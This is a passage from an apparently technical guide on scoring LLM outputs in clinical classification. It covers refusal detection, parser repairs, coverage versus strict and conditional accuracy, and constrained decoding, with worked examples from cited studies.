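Keyword rules take little compute and give the same result every time. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, checked one such rule by hand, again on non-medical text. Three small models answered questions about social situations, such as renting a room to someone with a specified nationality and mental health history. The rule flagged any response that contained "I cannot", "I can't" or "I'm not able", or that was shorter than 50 characters. It flagged 67 of 360 responses, and a human reader confirmed 63 as refusals, a precision of 94%. In all four false positives, the phrase appeared in the middle of a substantive answer.

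All 54 flagged responses that opened with the phrase were refusals, compared with 9 of the 13 in which it came later. A rule that checked only the opening would have avoided the four false positives but missed those nine refusals.

False positives could easily be more common in clinical work, because clinicians often write phrases such as "cannot rule out cellulitis". A model that explains its answer may also quote the patient: "He says 'I can't make a fist', so this needs urgent-clinician-review."

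A keyword rule can also miss refusals. In a second set of 360 responses, the original rule found 71 refusals instead of 91 because it matched only a straight apostrophe in "can't", and 20 refusals used a curly one. All 20 were answers to prompts about North Koreans, so the error also hid most of a disparity. The one model that refused did so 1.76 times as often for North Koreans as for Americans, but the ratio calculated with the original rule was only 1.15. Kashif and colleagues searched the unflagged responses for other refusal phrases and found no more refusals, but they did not read a random sample to estimate recall.

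A list of refusal phrases that works for one model may fail on another. Dai and colleagues read the first run from each model and wrote a separate list for each. Their lists caught every refusal in those runs, but a later version of a model may word its refusals differently.

A judge model can recognize a refusal however it is worded, but testers need to check the judge too. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedCounterFact, a set of questions about clinical trials with the real treatment replaced by a nonsense word, an unrelated treatment, an everyday object or a poison. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check 1,600 answers for refusals, and it found none. They then read 100 cases and judged its decisions reasonable.

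Even if this check found no refusals among the 100 answers, the true rate could be as high as 3%, or 48 of the 1,600. A sample without refusals also can't show whether the judge would detect one. Adding a few dozen known refusals, in various wordings, to the answers the judge classifies would test that.

Human reading is the standard for checking the other two methods, although people also find some classes hard to tell apart. Tian read 226 responses without seeing which model or prompt had produced them and compared the results with those of a parser, a program that extracts the answer by fixed rules. Agreement (kappa) was 0.93 on whether a response contained a usable rating but 0.81 on its class. Most of the disagreements were among truncations, refusals and hedges. A week later, Tian reread 68 of the responses and extracted the same value from each, or again found none. This shows that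 Tian was consistent, but another reader might have disagreed, so two people working independently would be better. Kashif and colleagues also relied on a single reader.

A closed label set makes this checking easier, because nearly all refusals will be among the responses without a valid label. If 4% of 5,000 responses are unusable, two people can read all 200. They should also read a sample of the accepted responses that contain more than the bare label, in case the parser has pulled a label out of a refusal. Tian's similar sample included all 26 responses on which two versions of the parser disagreed, 100 other responses that the stricter version rejected, and 100 accepted responses longer than a bare number.

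### Two definitions of refusal

Refusal rates from different papers may not be comparable, because researchers define refusal differently. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a test of medical question answering in nine languages, counted a response as a refusal only if the model explicitly declined and gave no substantive information. By that definition, none of the four models checked refused more than 0.44% of the time. Under the MedCounterFact judge's prompt, vague answers and those that gave only general safety advice also counted as refusals, but an answer with a disclaimer did not if it still addressed the question.

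Suppose a model returns this for the man with the infected forearm:

> It's important to take any wound seriously. If you have concerns about your symptoms, please speak to a healthcare professional.

This response is a refusal under the MedCounterFact definition, because it contains only general advice, but not under the HealMed definition, because the model never declines. The procedure above classes it as a hedge. If 1,000 responses included 5 explicit refusals and 20 like this one, the refusal rate would be 0.5% under the HealMed definition and 2.5% under the MedCounterFact definition. Reporting refusals and hedges separately shows readers how much the refusal rate depends on the definition.

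Dai and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to repeat the Wikipedia article on abortion in 100 separate runs. The model explicitly refused in 88 of them. In the other 12, it neither repeated the text nor said it was refusing. A keyword rule would have put the refusal rate at 88%, although the model never completed the task.

A model's stated reason for refusing is also weak evidence of the cause. GPT-4.1 often gave an article's length as the reason, but the data include more than 380 instances in which it repeated an article longer than one it had refused on those grounds. A response that cites length in this way is a refusal, not a truncation, because the model ended it normally.

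### Fair repairs and guesses

Some responses contain a permitted label in slightly the wrong form, and rejecting them all would make a system look worse than it is. Repairing such a response is fair if two people who see only the response and the written label definitions would always choose the same label.

| Response | Repair | Fair? |
|---|---|---|
| "Urgent clinician review." | Ignore capitals, hyphens and the full stop | Yes |
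| "Label: urgent-clinician-review" | Remove a fixed prefix | Yes |
| "Potentially serious or worsening symptoms that a clinician should review within 24 to 48 hours" | Match the exact definition of a label | Yes |
| "urgent" | Choose the label with the most similar spelling | No, it could mean an emergency |
| "self-care or schedule-visit" | Take the first label | No, the model did not choose |
| "This does not need emergency-referral" | Accept any label found in the text | No, the response rules that label out |
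| A blank | Fill in the most common label | No, there is no answer to repair |

A parser that searches too freely can extract ratings the model never gave. When a response contained no digits, Tian's original parser accepted a number word anywhere in it, so in some Chinese refusals it read a word meaning "a" or "one" as a rating of 1. A stricter version accepted a number only where it clearly served as the rating. The two versions differed on 26 responses, and a human reader agreed with the strict version on 20 of them and with the original on 2.

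Whether a repair is fair also depends on the task. The strict parser scored "5-6" as 5.5, which is reasonable for ratings that the researcher will average. Triage has no label halfway between schedule-visit and urgent-clinician-review, so picking one for an output that gives both would be a guess.

Some teams use a second model to extract the label from free text. Mo and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and checked 70 of its extractions against labels from two human annotators. It was right on 93% of them, but it recognized only 10 of the 13 answers that the annotators had labelled "uncertain" and turned the other three into definite findings. In a clinical system, that error would record a label where the first model had abstained. Their prompt told the extracting model to take the answer from the response and not to give its own view. Testers can make this instruction easier to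 follow by withholding the clinical note, which gives the model less information for forming its own answer.

Testers must set the repair rules before they see any results, because a small change to the rules can make a large difference for a rare label. Suppose a model found 17 of the 26 emergencies in Zhou and Li's test and answered "urgent" for five of the other nine. Counting "urgent" as emergency-referral would raise recall from 65% to 85%. That rule might seem reasonable, but a tester who adopted it after seeing the results would know that it improved the score.

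Sometimes the results reveal a fault in the rules. Tian registered a plan for this before reading any responses. If the reading revealed a systematic error, Tian would correct the parser, repeat the analysis and report both versions. It revealed five. In one, the parser recorded the unfinished phrase "I would rate a human's reliability between 5" as a rating of 5.

Correcting the parser changed the classification of 33 of the 6,784 responses and raised the number of unusable outputs from 932 to 947, with almost no effect on the study's findings. Tian kept the original strict parser for the main results. The corrections were based on the 226 responses that Tian had read, so those responses could no longer fairly test the corrected parser's accuracy. A hospital that corrects its rules after reading a set of responses needs new ones to test them.

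## Scoring a system when some answers are missing

Once testers have sorted the outputs, they must decide how the unusable ones affect the score. They can count them as wrong, leave them out, replace them with random labels or treat them as cases for a person to review. This choice alone can change a model's accuracy by several percentage points, which can be more than the difference between two competing models.

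### Coverage and two kinds of accuracy

*Coverage* is the share of all inputs for which the system gives a usable answer. *Strict accuracy* is the share of all inputs that the system answers correctly, so an unusable output counts as wrong. *Conditional accuracy* is the share of usable answers that are correct.

Suppose a system labels 1,000 notes with one of four triage levels. It returns 920 usable answers, of which 828 are correct.

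coverage = 920 ÷ 1,000 = 92.0%

conditional accuracy = 828 ÷ 920 = 90.0%

strict accuracy = 828 ÷ 1,000 = 82.8%

The three are linked, because the number of usable answers cancels out:

strict accuracy = coverage × conditional accuracy

Strict accuracy is the share of notes answered multiplied by conditional accuracy, here 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.828. A reader with any two of these figures can work out the third, but can infer little from one alone. A system with 90% conditional accuracy has a strict accuracy of 90% if it answers every note, but 45% if it answers half of them.

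In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) had 32 models judge how much blame people deserved, a non-medical task with the same scoring problem. They calculated accuracy from valid outputs only and reported the share of valid outputs separately, because a model can agree closely with human judges when it gives a valid answer but fail to give one reliably.

Permitted abstentions count as usable answers, so a system that abstained on every note would have perfect coverage. Testers therefore need to report the number of abstentions along with coverage.

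Coverage also depends on whether it is measured by item or by patient. If a registry needs eight items per patient and each item has an independent 4% chance of failure, coverage is 96% by item, but only about 72% of patients (0.96⁸) will have a complete record.

### Four ways to score a missing answer

| Convention | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 828 ÷ 1,000 | 82.8% |
| Exclude | 828 ÷ 920 | 90.0% |
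| Replace with a random label | (828 + 80 ÷ 4) ÷ 1,000 | 84.8% on average |
| Treat as abstention | 828 right, 92 wrong, 80 for a person | 82.8% right, 9.2% wrong, 8.0% unanswered |

Fuchs and colleagues counted unusable outputs as wrong when they scored the cancer registry items. This method suits a system that writes straight into a database. It is also hard to game, since declining difficult notes doesn't raise a model's score. Its weakness is that a blank gets the same penalty as a wrong label.

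Excluding cases with missing answers scores each model on a different set of cases. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, excluded between 2.1% and 9.6% of cases depending on the model, but also compared the three best models on cases that all three had answered.

Excluding invalid answers can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on more than 500,000 questions and answers built from public catalogues of medical codes, then tested them on 2,024 short German descriptions of tumours. Training cut malformed codes to nearly zero for almost all the models. But the researchers calculated accuracy over valid codes only, which they warn can overstate the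 accuracy of an untrained model that returns many invalid ones.

Scoring only the valid answers can understate how much training helps. Suppose an untrained model gives a valid code for half the tumours and gets 20% of those right, while the trained version gives a valid code for all of them and gets 50% right. Conditional accuracy, the share of valid codes that are correct, rises by a factor of 2.5, from 20% to 50%, but the number of correctly coded tumours rises fivefold, from 10% to 50% of the total. Lenz and colleagues therefore add a second count that treats invalid codes as wrong.

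Random replacement gives each note with a missing answer one of the four labels at random, so on average 20 of the 80 are correct. The number varies between draws, and in about 95% of them the accuracy would fall between 84.0% and 85.6%. Testers can avoid this variation by adding the expected 20 correct answers instead of drawing labels.

The fourth convention counts missing answers as a separate outcome. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested answers to patients' questions about breathing problems. It classed a response as "no explicit triage recommendation" if the response gave no timing or place of care for the case described. The other classes included exact matches, under-triage and over-triage.

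Calling the 80 missing answers abstentions makes sense only if someone reads those notes. If clinicians read them and label 95% correctly, the combined total is 904 correct out of 1,000, compared with 828 if nobody reads them.

### Bounds on the missing answers

None of these figures measures how accurate the system would have been if it had answered every note. Without assumptions about the 80 missing answers, testers can only give a range for that accuracy, from 82.8% if all 80 would have been wrong to 90.8% (908 out of 1,000) if all would have been right. The width of the range always equals the share of answers that are missing, here 8 percentage points.

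The conditional accuracy of 90.0% is near the top of this range because it amounts to assuming that the system would have got 72 of the 80 missing answers right, whereas random replacement amounts to assuming it would have got 20 right.

The bounds are useful for comparing systems. A second system that answers every note and gets 92% right is more accurate than the first would be even if all the first system's missing answers had been correct. A system that gets 87% right may or may not be more accurate than the first would be if it answered every note, but it would still be more useful today because it delivers 870 correct labels instead of 828.

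Sometimes the scoring rule makes almost no difference. In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?* (2026), models filled in 25 fields for each of 1,113 reports. Many reports did not state every field; tumour thickness was missing from 711. Counting blank answers as the same as the options that stand for a missing value changed mean accuracy by only about 0.0002. This check takes little work once the outputs are sorted, and it shows readers whether the scoring rule affects the results.

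### How an average can hide missing emergencies

Suppose 20 of the 1,000 notes describe emergencies. The system gives unusable outputs for 8 of them and labels 11 of the other 12 correctly. Its recall for emergencies is 11 out of 12 (92%) if the unusable outputs are excluded, and 11 out of 20 (55%) under strict scoring. Nine patients who need emergency care have no emergency label, and the 92% figure excludes eight of them.

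The overall accuracy hardly reflects this. If the system had labelled all 20 emergencies correctly, strict accuracy would have risen only from 82.8% to 83.7%. A breakdown by label shows the problem at once (the split among the other three labels is also invented):

| Correct label | Notes | Usable | Correct | Coverage | Conditional recall | Strict recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-care | 480 | 460 | 427 | 95.8% | 92.8% | 89.0% |
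| Schedule-visit | 320 | 300 | 268 | 93.8% | 89.3% | 83.8% |
| Urgent-clinician-review | 180 | 148 | 122 | 82.2% | 82.4% | 67.8% |
| Emergency-referral | 20 | 12 | 11 | 60.0% | 91.7% | 55.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 828 | 92.0% | 90.0% | 82.8% |

Emergencies are 2% of the notes but 10% of the unusable outputs, which could easily happen if a filter reacts to wording about overdoses or violence. The unweighted mean of the four recalls is 89.1% with exclusion and 73.9% with strict scoring. This 15-point gap is twice the gap in overall accuracy because the mean, like macro-F1, weights every label equally.

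An unusable output assigns no label, so it should lower recall but not change precision. If the system labelled 15 notes as emergencies and 11 of them were, its precision is 73% under either convention. F1 is 0.81 with conditional recall and 0.63 with strict recall.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of labels in the test. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* found an overall accuracy of 89.11% on 50 invented cases, 25 of which needed immediate emergency evaluation. A program that always recommended immediate evaluation would have scored 50% on those cases, but would score only 2% on the 1,000 notes above.

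### When exclusion is harmless

If the system had answered every note, its accuracy would have been:

coverage × accuracy on the answered notes + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on the missing notes

Conditional accuracy equals accuracy on all notes only if the system would have been as accurate on the missing notes as it was on the ones it answered. This holds if the unusable outputs are unrelated to both the difficulty of the notes and their correct labels, as when a network fault drops requests at random. But the system may be more likely to hedge or give a malformed answer on notes that are hard to label. If it would have been right on only half of the 80 missing notes, its accuracy on all 1,000 would be 86.8%, which is 3.2 points below its conditional accuracy.

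The labels of the unanswered notes matter even if those notes are no harder than the rest. If a filter blocked every emergency note, the conditional accuracy would measure only how well the system sorts the other three kinds of patient.

Testers can check for both problems. They can calculate coverage separately for each label and kind of edge case to see where missing answers cluster. In the heart-registry study by Matheson and colleagues, they clustered on questions about timing. To learn whether the notes with missing answers are harder in general, testers can run a second model on all the notes. If it gets 88% of the answered notes right but only 60% of the others, the first system's conditional accuracy is probably higher than its accuracy would be on all the notes.

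Even harmless exclusion only makes the estimate of accuracy fair. The 80 patients still have no label.

### Random labels in BRIDGE

*BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is probably the largest test to use random replacement. It ran 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from 59 collections of clinical text in nine languages. When a task had a fixed set of labels, it replaced each invalid output with a label chosen at random from that set. On other tasks, such as finding drug names or summarizing a note, it treated the invalid output as an empty response, which normally scores zero.

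They ran every model in three ways: with instructions only, with a request to reason step by step, and with five worked examples. Their supplement gives the share of valid responses for each, averaged over all the tasks. These four models show the range:

| Model | Instructions only | Step-by-step reasoning | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| BioMistral-7B | 90.6% | 24.4% | 92.7% |
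| OpenBioLLM-8B | 56.1% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| Meditron-7B | 50.8% | 52.1% | 72.0% |

All four models are old, and the last three are small and were trained on medical text. When given only instructions, 88 of the 95 models gave valid responses more than 80% of the time, so the replacement rule mostly affects the weakest models.

For those models it can matter a great deal. On a task with *k* labels, random replacement adds on average:

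(1 − coverage) ÷ *k*

If each missing answer is replaced with a random label, a model that never gave a valid answer would score on average 50% on a yes-or-no task, 25% on a task with four labels, and almost nothing on a task with thousands of codes. If a model answers half of a set of yes-or-no questions and gets 60% of those right, its strict accuracy is 30%, but random replacement raises its score to about 55%. A model that answers every question and gets 55% right would receive the same score, although it gives almost twice as many correct answers.

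Replacing missing answers with random guesses is reasonable for comparing how well models understand clinical text, because it gives every model the same floor. Without this rule, the model's strict accuracy on yes-or-no questions was 30%, which is below chance, even though it did better than chance on the questions it answered. The adjusted score is a poor guide for a hospital choosing a system, because no hospital would fill in missing diagnoses at random.

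Random labels seem to have raised OpenBioLLM-8B's scores on classification tasks. With instructions only, it scored 45.7 out of 100 on diagnosis and prognosis tasks, which are mostly classification, and 3.0 on initial patient assessment tasks, which involve more extraction. GPT-4o scored 77.4 and 36.0 on the same two groups of tasks. Classification is easier for both models, but OpenBioLLM-8B's much larger relative drop is what one would expect if many of its classification answers were random labels and many of its other answers were blank.

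Changes in coverage can also be mistaken for changes in understanding. Five worked examples raised OpenBioLLM-8B's overall score from 14.2 to 33.1. If its usable answers had been equally good both times, the higher coverage alone would have raised the score to roughly 24 (14.2 × 95.7 ÷ 56.1). So about half the gain may come from format. This estimate is rough because coverage varied between tasks and the random labels had already raised the lower score.

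The rule can hide a loss in the same way. Asking BioMistral-7B to reason step by step cut its valid responses by almost three-quarters but its overall score only by about half, from 20.4 to 10.8. Random labels may explain part of the difference. Readers could work out how much from the valid rates for each task, but not from an average over all the tasks. Wu and colleagues still deserve credit for publishing the average, because the scores alone would not show that BioMistral-7B had mostly stopped giving valid answers.

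### Whether a missing answer is safer than a guess

Shih, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multimodal Large Language Models for Cystoscopic Image Interpretation and Bladder Lesion Classification* that an invalid output should sometimes count in a system's favor. Their study used images from cystoscopy, a camera examination of the bladder, so only its method is relevant to clinical text.

Four models assigned one of seven labels to each of 113 images of growths and similar-looking lesions. The researchers converted each label into a yes or no for whether the patient needed a biopsy. In the main analysis, they counted invalid outputs, such as a statement that the model could not answer, as wrong. In a second analysis, they excluded them. They reasoned that such an output may be an abstention, which prompts a clinician to look and so may be safer than a guess.

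ChatGPT-4o gave eight invalid outputs. Its accuracy on the biopsy question was 69.0% (78 of 113) in the main analysis, which counted those outputs as wrong, and 74.3% (78 of 105) in the second, which excluded them. OpenAI's o3 model gave one invalid output, and its accuracy rose only from 73.5% to 74.1%. ChatGPT-4o therefore ranked slightly ahead of o3 in the second analysis, despite getting five fewer images right.

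The published figures allow a partial test of the argument that an invalid output is safer than a guess. The change in each label's recall implies that six of ChatGPT-4o's eight invalid outputs were for the 40 lesions that needed no biopsy. It answered for the remaining 34, but was right on only 11 and recommended an unnecessary biopsy for the other 23. At that error rate, answering for the six would have added about four unnecessary biopsies, so an invalid output was probably safer for these patients.

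The other two invalid outputs were for cancers. ChatGPT-4o was right on 67 of the 71 biopsy-worthy lesions it gave an answer for, so it would probably have recommended a biopsy for both. The one invalid output from o3 was for a suspected carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that urologists often miss. A urologist already looking at the screen loses little when the model fails to answer, but if software sorted the images and treated a missing answer as "no biopsy", the patient could lose the chance of an early diagnosis.

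A missing answer is better than a guess when:

cost of having a person handle it < chance that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess

For lesions that needed no biopsy, ChatGPT-4o was wrong 68% of the time, so a missing answer is better than the model's answer if handling it is less than about two-thirds as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. For lesions that did need one, the model was wrong 6% of the time, so a missing answer is better only if handling it is less than about one-seventeenth as bad as a missed biopsy. That may well be true when the lesion is a cancer and a urologist is present, but it is plainly false if nobody reviews the case.

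Another comparison in the study gives the argument some support. Adding short descriptions of the seven kinds of lesion to the prompt reduced ChatGPT-4o's invalid outputs from eight to two, but the number of correct biopsy decisions stayed at 78. This would happen if the model had been failing to answer on images it would have got wrong. However, the new prompt also changed some of its other answers, and eight images are too few to settle the matter. The same comparison shows a drawback of conditional accuracy, which fell from 74.3% to 70.3% even though the model got the same number of images right.

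The main analysis counts invalid outputs as wrong, which on a yes-or-no question can record them as the opposite of the correct answer. The published precision of ChatGPT-4o's biopsy recommendations, 69.8%, matches 67 correct recommendations out of 96, but those 96 include the six lesions for which it made no recommendation. Without them, precision is 67 out of 90, or 74.4%. Software that calculates these measures needs a third category for "no answer".

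To credit a system for its missing answers, testers would need to show that each unanswered note reaches a person and that the system tends not to answer notes it would otherwise get wrong. They can test the second condition by changing the prompt or settings until the system answers the notes it had left unanswered, then comparing its accuracy on them with its accuracy on the rest.

### What to report

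Confidence intervals matter for coverage as well as accuracy, and testers should calculate them by patient or by note. In *Can decision models extract clinical data from cancer pathology reports?*, the 25 answers about one report are not independent, because one confusing report can spoil several fields. The study therefore used a bootstrap on whole reports, in which a program draws 1,113 reports at random from the original 1,113, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the scores form the interval. Yu and colleagues resampled whole scenarios in the same way, since several of their questions could concern one event. Unusable outputs should stay in the data being resampled so that coverage also varies between draws.

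Repeated runs show whether the same notes fail each time. If 8% of outputs failed at random, fewer than one note in 1,000 would fail in all three runs, and retrying would solve the problem. If most of the failures recur, the cause lies in those notes or in how the system handles them. Testers should not pool the runs when they calculate a confidence interval, because the repeats add no new notes.

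The table below lists the minimum a reader needs to judge a system, filled in for the worked example. The output classes and the second and third runs are invented to complete the table. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, assuming the notes are independent.

| Item | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Unusable outputs count as wrong in the main score |
| Outputs by class | 920 valid labels, 22 invalid labels, 21 blocked requests, 14 refusals, 10 malformed structures, 9 hedges, 3 truncations, 1 transport error; the task offered no abstention |
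| Coverage | 92.0% (90.2% to 93.5%) |
| Coverage by label | Self-care 95.8%, schedule-visit 93.8%, urgent-clinician-review 82.2%, emergency-referral 60.0% |
| Strict accuracy | 82.8% (80.3% to 85.0%) |
| Conditional accuracy | 90.0% (87.9% to 91.8%) |
| Bounds for the missing answers | 82.8% to 90.8% |
| Strict recall for emergencies | 11 of 20, 55% (34% to 74%) |
| Conditional recall for emergencies | 11 of 12, 92% (65% to 99%) |
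| Coverage in three runs | 92.0%, 91.4%, 92.3% |
| Strict accuracy in three runs | 82.8%, 82.1%, 83.0% |
| Notes with unusable outputs | 104 in at least one run, 61 in all three |

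## Keeping answers within the label set

Developers can prevent most invalid labels. The easiest methods change only the prompt, and the most thorough ones change how the model picks each token. All of these methods control the form of the answer but don't improve how well the model interprets the note.

### Why answers leave the list

When a model writes freely, a permitted label is one of many reasonable ways to express its answer. For the man with the infected forearm, the model might write a synonym ("see a doctor soon"), part of a definition ("potentially serious symptoms") or two labels joined by "or". It might begin with an explanation and reach the token limit before giving a label. Some software asks for a *tool call*, in which the model fills in the fields of a function for the software to run, but the model may write ordinary text instead.

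Several of these problems arose in the cancer registry study by Fuchs and colleagues. The patients all came from one North Carolina health system, and each had one of seven cancers. Five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-OSS-120b, GPT-OSS-20b, Gemma 12b and Llama 3.1 8b) read a median of 39 relevant reports per patient. The prompt described each registry variable, gave its allowed values and quoted the official coding instructions, but included no worked examples. The reference answers were existing entries by trained registrars.

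Models still returned invalid values when given a list of the allowed ones. Gemma and Llama returned the most, usually by rewording a code or a variable's definition. The invalid outputs from the three stronger models were mostly blank fields.

A blank or partial date may reflect the record more accurately than a complete one. When the reports did not establish an exact date, the three stronger models typically gave the year or the month. The registry field accepted only a full eight-digit date, so "March 2019" would be invalid even if the record supported nothing more precise. A guessed full date would be valid, so judging models only by their number of invalid values would favor those that guess, as the two smaller ones seemed to do.

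### Listing the labels and showing examples

The first remedy is to put every label in the prompt with its definition, and to tell the model to return exactly one of them and nothing else. A fairly long list seems to reduce performance only slightly. In the registry study, the best models had F1 scores of around 0.8 on variables with fewer than ten allowed values and about 0.77 on those with 36 to 96. A classification with thousands of codes will not fit comfortably in a prompt, so systems for such tasks usually retrieve a few candidate codes first.

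In *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, Saha and Edgcomb (2026) suggest four changes to the prompt if formatting errors persist: asking for the structured output only, prohibiting commentary, limiting the format to the essential fields, and showing a template of the expected response. Their tutorial uses synthetic mental health notes, and they do not claim to measure how much each change helps.

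The layout of a prompt can affect whether a model keeps to the answer format, even when the instructions are equivalent. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (Zahran, Fouda and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on Arabic and English datasets, mostly social media posts rather than clinical notes. It compared a single-paragraph prompt that told the model to answer as a psychologist with an equivalent prompt that had separate headings for the task, the guidelines and the post. On tasks with several possible disorders, the prompt with headings scored 14.5 points higher in balanced accuracy (the average recall over all labels). But among responses that could be parsed under both prompts, the paragraph scored 1.6 points higher. The headings had made the models follow the format, with no sign that they improved the diagnoses.

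Zahran and colleagues then added one example for each label to the prompt with headings and retested two of the models. Invalid answers fell, most noticeably for GPT-4o mini. Only one combination of model and dataset still had more than 10% invalid answers (16%). The five worked examples in BRIDGE had a similar effect on some small medical models.

The effect of a prompt also depends heavily on the model. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned 2,186 students' questionnaire scores into short written profiles. Three models had to predict whether each student would screen positive on a separate depression questionnaire and return a label, a probability and a line of evidence in JSON, a text format with named fields. A response was invalid if the software could not extract a usable probability after limited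 repairs.

| Prompt | Gemini 3 Flash preview | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| More detailed rules | 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed rules and two examples | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed rules and four examples | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Changing the prompt affected Gemini's invalid rate but had no apparent effect on GPT's or Claude's, so testing only GPT or Claude would have missed the effect. For Gemini, the more detailed rules raised the invalid rate from 1.2% to 6.4%, and four examples cut it to 0.2%. The examples also showed the output format and sample probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show which part helped. The 200-token response limit may have contributed to the invalid outputs, since the line of evidence had to fit within it too.

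Examples had the opposite effect in *FLARE* (Madhavan, Antonie and Scott, 2025), a study of election misinformation. GPT-4 Turbo sorted 900 texts into six kinds of manipulation, attempting each text six times with each prompt. Each answer had to consist of a label, a colon and a brief explanation, and a text counted as a failure if none of the six attempts had that form.

| Prompt | Failures out of 900 | Due to parsing |
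|---|---|---|
| Short definitions, no examples | 13 | 0 |
| Two examples per label added | 476 | 337 |
| Formal definitions, guiding questions and one example per label | 44 | 0 |

Madhavan and colleagues describe this as a 38-fold increase in failures, from 1.4% to 52.9%. The third prompt also contained examples but caused no parsing failures, so examples alone cannot explain the increase. According to the researchers, the examples in the second prompt introduced prefixes and extra text. The parser would reject an answer such as "Classification: Conspiracy", which names a permitted label but not in the required form.

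The two results therefore conflict less than they appear to. A model learns the output format from examples as well as the task. The parser in the Arabic study searched the whole response for "yes" or "no", so a stray prefix didn't make an answer invalid, whereas the FLARE parser was strict. Developers who use examples should write them in exactly the form the parser accepts, and run the parser on them before running the model.

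### Repairs and retries

Exact-match repair adds almost no computation because it needs no further call to the model. Fuchs and colleagues corrected three predictable errors: wrong separators in dates, a missing period in the code for a tumour's site, and a code's definition given in place of the code. They accepted a definition only if the model had reproduced it exactly. For FLARE, removing the fixed prefix "Classification:" would have recovered an unknown but possibly large share of the 337 parsing failures.

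Saha and Edgcomb give an example of a repair that goes too far: shortening "Simple Schizophrenia" to "schizophrenia" replaces one diagnosis with another.

Zahran and colleagues' yes-or-no parser rejected any response that contained both "yes" and "no". Their parser for several disorders accepted any listed disorder it found, so it could have recorded "no sign of depression" as "depression".

A retry is a second call in which the software sends the note again with a message describing the error, such as "'semi-urgent' is not a permitted label. Return exactly one of the following four." The message should not suggest which label is closest, because the answer would then partly reflect the software's guess. Retrying is riskier when the first response was "there is not enough information to say", because the model may then choose a label that the note does not support.

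Retrying does little for notes that fail repeatedly. In *Schema Enforcement and Structured-Output Stability in Locally Deployed LLMs*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three small models edit 70 real admission notes and return the result as JSON with four fields. When they requested JSON only in the prompt, Mistral 7B failed on 15 to 18 notes in each of three runs, and still failed on 13 to 15 after a retry. Across the three runs, 17 of the 70 notes had at least one failure that the retry did not fix.

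A less obvious cause of invalid outputs was the placement of the instructions. Most models accept standing instructions in a system message, separate from the user's message. The local set-up for Mistral did not support system messages, so the researchers put everything in the user's message. They then tried both arrangements on a Llama model, which returned 12 invalid outputs in 700 first attempts with separate messages and 55 in 700 with everything combined. Separating the messages takes no extra work where the model allows it.

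### Tool calls and schemas

A *schema* is a machine-readable description of the answer that gives each field's name, type and, optionally, allowed values. A schema for the triage task would have one field, "label", with four allowed strings. A developer can include the schema in the prompt as an instruction, check the finished response against it, or use it to constrain each token as the model writes. Only the last prevents an invalid label. Some providers also offer a weaker JSON mode, which asks for well-formed JSON but does not check the fields against a schema. The depression study used a JSON-object constraint of this kind, and Gemini still returned 220 invalid outputs over the four prompts.

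Tool calls include a schema, but they can fail for reasons unrelated to the note. Fuchs and colleagues asked all five models to return their answers through a tool. GPT-OSS-120b failed about one call in four and GPT-OSS-20b about one in twelve, while the other three models failed only a handful of calls each. GPT-OSS-20b then output part of its hidden system message, which included the words "you have no access to tools". The researchers think this contradiction probably caused the failures. For GPT-OSS-120b, they changed the prompt to ask for JSON at the end of an ordinary response and extracted it with a pattern search.

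After that change, GPT-OSS-120b was one of the two best models in the study. A team that counted the failed calls as the model's errors without investigating further would have rejected it because of a line in the serving software. The published scores do not reflect such failures well, because the researchers scored each variable only on patients for whom all five models completed the query.

Yang and colleagues enforced a schema in their study of admission notes, and all 630 outputs were valid (three models, each run three times on 70 notes). Because the study included only 70 notes, up to 4% of notes could still fail, by the rule of three.

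### Constrained decoding

Software enforces a schema or a list of labels through *constrained decoding*, which blocks any token that would take the answer outside the permitted set. It works as follows:

1. Before the model runs, a program converts the label set into rules that give the allowed next tokens after each partial answer.
2. The model reads the note and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
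3. The program sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero. This step is called *masking*.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again. This is *renormalising*.
5. It picks a token from those that remain, adds it to the answer and returns to step 2 until the answer is complete.

Suppose the question is whether a note documents a penicillin allergy and the permitted answers are "yes" and "no". The model gives "yes" a probability of 0.04 and "no" 0.02. The other 0.94 goes to everything else, including "Unable", the first word of "Unable to determine". Masking removes the 0.94 and leaves 0.06. Renormalising then gives:

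"yes" = 0.04 ÷ 0.06 = 67%

"no" = 0.02 ÷ 0.06 = 33%

If the software always takes the most probable token, it will return "yes" every time. The output is valid, and nothing in it shows that the model put only 6% of its probability on either answer. A second note, for which the model really was choosing between the two, would produce the same result:

| Next token | First note, before masking | Second note, before masking | Either note, after masking |
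|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.04 | 0.64 | 67% |
| "no" | 0.02 | 0.32 | 33% |
| Everything else | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0% |

For the first note, the constrained model returns an allergy entry that looks like any other. Without the constraint, it would probably have returned an unusable output, which software can count and send to a person.

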